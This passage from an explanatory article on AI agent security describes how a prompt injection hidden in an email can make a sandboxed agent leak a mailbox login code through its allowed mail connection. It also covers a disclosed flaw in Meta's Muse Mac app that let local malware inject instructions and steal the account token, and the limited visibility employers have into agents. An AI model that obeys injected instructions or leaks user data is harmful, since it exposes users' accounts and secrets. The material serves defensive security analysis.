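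|---|---|
| The login code from the chat | The agent can't find it |
| The installation of a program | The program may run in the agent's account, but can't change Windows or reach the user's desktop |
| The deletion of the user's photos | Windows blocks this unless the user has allowed the six folders |
| A copy of last week's email from the bank | The agent finds the email and sends it |
| A login code that arrived by email | The agent finds the code and sends it |

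The last two requests succeed because they don't require the agent to cross the boundary. The emails are on the mail company's servers, the agent has a valid sign-in, and sending mail is part of its task. Moving the agent to a virtual machine or a cloud PC wouldn't change either result.

Network rules don't help much here. MXC can limit a program to a few addresses, so the agent could be allowed to contact only the mail service. That would stop an attack that sent the code to an unfamiliar website. But the agent has to reply to the man who wrote the hostile line, so the mail connection has to stay open, and the stolen text can leave through it.

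CodeReport Global describes the same limit for developers. A container controls the files and connections on one machine, but not which changes an account may make on a remote service. In Microsoft's website example, the container protected the server configuration because it was a file the container controlled. If the agent had held a key to the server's online control panel, the container could have blocked the whole connection, but generally couldn't have blocked only the damaging request.

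The service then has to impose the limit. A mail provider could offer a sign-in that lets the agent read one message and reply only to its sender, or one that lets it draft messages but not send them. The agent could also have its own email address, much as it can have a separate account on the computer. The user would forward the invitation to that address, and the agent would reply under its own name. A hostile instruction in an email could then expose only what people had forwarded. Cloud PCs for agents already work partly this way, since the agents sign in with their own identities.

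This is less convenient. The host of the dinner gets a reply from an unfamiliar address, the agent can no longer find the invitation by itself, and the user still has to share the calendar so that the agent can check the date. But an agent that can search the whole mailbox can leak any part of it, even if it runs in a sandbox on the device.

### The flaw in Muse's Mac app

Meta's Muse shows why isolation has to work in the other direction too. Meta had put a lot of effort into containing the agent, giving each account its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Passwords and keys for connected services are stored outside the compartment where the agent runs. A supervising program, Sentinel, inserts the real credential only when a request leaves the machine, so the model never holds a credential it could reveal.

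On 17 September 2026, nine days after the launch, Meta released a Mac version that could use local files, messages, notes and the calendar with the user's permission. Four days later, Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in it. Wardle once worked for the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and founded the Objective-See Foundation, which works on Mac security.

The Muse app had an undocumented setting that determined where it sent the user's dictation. Any program running under the user's account could change that setting to send the dictation to an attacker. According to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026), Wardle showed that such a program could read the dictation, add instructions that Muse treated as the user's, and capture the token the app used to prove to Meta that the user was signed in.

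The token was the most valuable because it worked for the whole account and on every device signed in to it. With it, an attacker could read the chat history and give Muse commands directly. Wardle made the Muse app on his iPhone report its exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices, and list the smart-home commands it could send. The phone was in Barcelona, according to *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). In Wardle's tests, Muse drafted messages but didn't send them by itself.

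None of this needed a special permission. macOS normally blocks an unknown program or asks the user when it tries to use the microphone, the user's messages or other apps' saved passwords. But macOS didn't guard this setting, and Muse already had the access the malicious program needed. The program got Muse to act for it instead of opening the messages or microphone itself, which makes Muse a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. Wardle also warned that security software might not detect the attack, because the requests came from a normal, signed app.

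Muse sent the token along with the redirected dictation, so the attack didn't break into the Mac's password store. Meta's cloud was carefully isolated, and the attack didn't show any breach of it, but that isolation didn't extend to the small program on the Mac that acted for the user. Recall's display program is a similar weak point.

### A day to fix, and a dispute about severity

Meta removed the setting from the public version of the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the patch on 22 September. He hadn't told Meta before he published. He said that users deserved to know the risk and that publication is often the fastest way to get such a flaw fixed. The speed of the fix supports his second point. But his demonstration code was public for about a day while the flaw was still open, and a patch doesn't by itself cancel a token that someone has already copied.

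Meta and Wardle disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Singleton of Meta called it a local privilege escalation, which gives extra power to a program already on the computer, rather than a remote exploit. Wardle told people not to install Muse and said it was "trivial to turn Muse into the ultimate backdoor". He added that a remote attacker could gain the necessary local access by tricking the user into running a single command, a common fraud in which a web page poses as a repair guide or a check that the visitor is human.

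Singleton correctly classified the flaw as an escalation, since an attacker needed existing access to the Mac to use it. That is little reassurance, because the attacker's gain in power was unusually large. Ordinary malware on a Mac triggers permission prompts as soon as it tries to collect messages or use the microphone. Malware that controlled Muse could use everything the owner had granted Muse, and could continue on the owner's phone.

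It's hard to say how many people were at risk. Muse had passed 2.5 million downloads by then, but that figure covers the 13 days since launch, and the Mac app had been out for only four of them. Nobody has reported a real attack through this flaw.

A separate account for the agent would have made the attack harder, because a program in the user's account can't normally change settings that belong to another account. Microsoft goes further in its principles and asks that even administrators have no special access to an agent that acts for someone else. That will be difficult on Windows, where administrators can usually take control of anything on the machine. Some part of the agent also has to stay on the user's desktop to receive requests. Malware there may be able to type or dictate a request as the user would, however well the rest of the agent is protected.

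### What an organisation can see

An employee can install Muse and connect it to the company's email in a few minutes, and Muse then has whatever access that employee has. Meta's software gives the user a record of what Muse has done and plans to do. Columbus looked for a similar record for employers and found none. Meta's launch documents described no console for administrators, no way to export activity to security monitoring systems, and no link to the tools companies use to stop confidential data from leaving. Meta hadn't replied to his questions when he published.

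His test shows how little an employer might notice. VentureBeat connected Muse to a Google spreadsheet and asked it to add a line about a business deal, which Muse did in nine seconds. VentureBeat also got Muse to build a small working program for tracking deals, using seven requests in plain language. The spreadsheet belonged to a personal account, so the test doesn't show whether a company's controls would have caught the change.

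A company's ability to see the connection depends partly on how the employee makes it. Many services use a system called OAuth, in which the employee approves the agent on the service's own page and the service records the approval. Administrators can list and cancel these approvals. An employee can also give Muse an API key, a long secret string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. The service then records no approval, so a control that monitors only OAuth misses the agent. The company has to look for newly issued keys and for odd activity in the service's logs. Its network monitors won't help much, because Muse's requests come from Meta's cloud and don't pass through the office.

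Companies can see much more of what an agent does when it runs in an environment they manage. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, Windows can label the activity of agents that run in the user's own session, so security staff can tell which tools an agent used and what it opened. On a cloud PC, the agent signs in under its own identity, and Microsoft's release notes (2026) describe a check at sign-in that the cloud PC complies with company rules. Microsoft's Agent 365 is also meant to find agents on employees' computers, starting with OpenClaw.

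Some of these controls weren't ready in October 2026, when *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that the policies companies would use to manage MXC containers were still due "soon". The controls also apply only to agents that run on managed machines or have been adapted to MXC. None of them covers an employee who uses Muse on a private phone, with a key to the company's customer database.

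Even a complete log may not reveal a leak. If the agent handled the invitation on a managed PC and gave away a code from the mailbox, the log could show only that it opened two emails and answered one, which would look normal. To notice the code, the employer would have to inspect the text of the reply, and a system that does this for agents will probably end up reading what employees write too.
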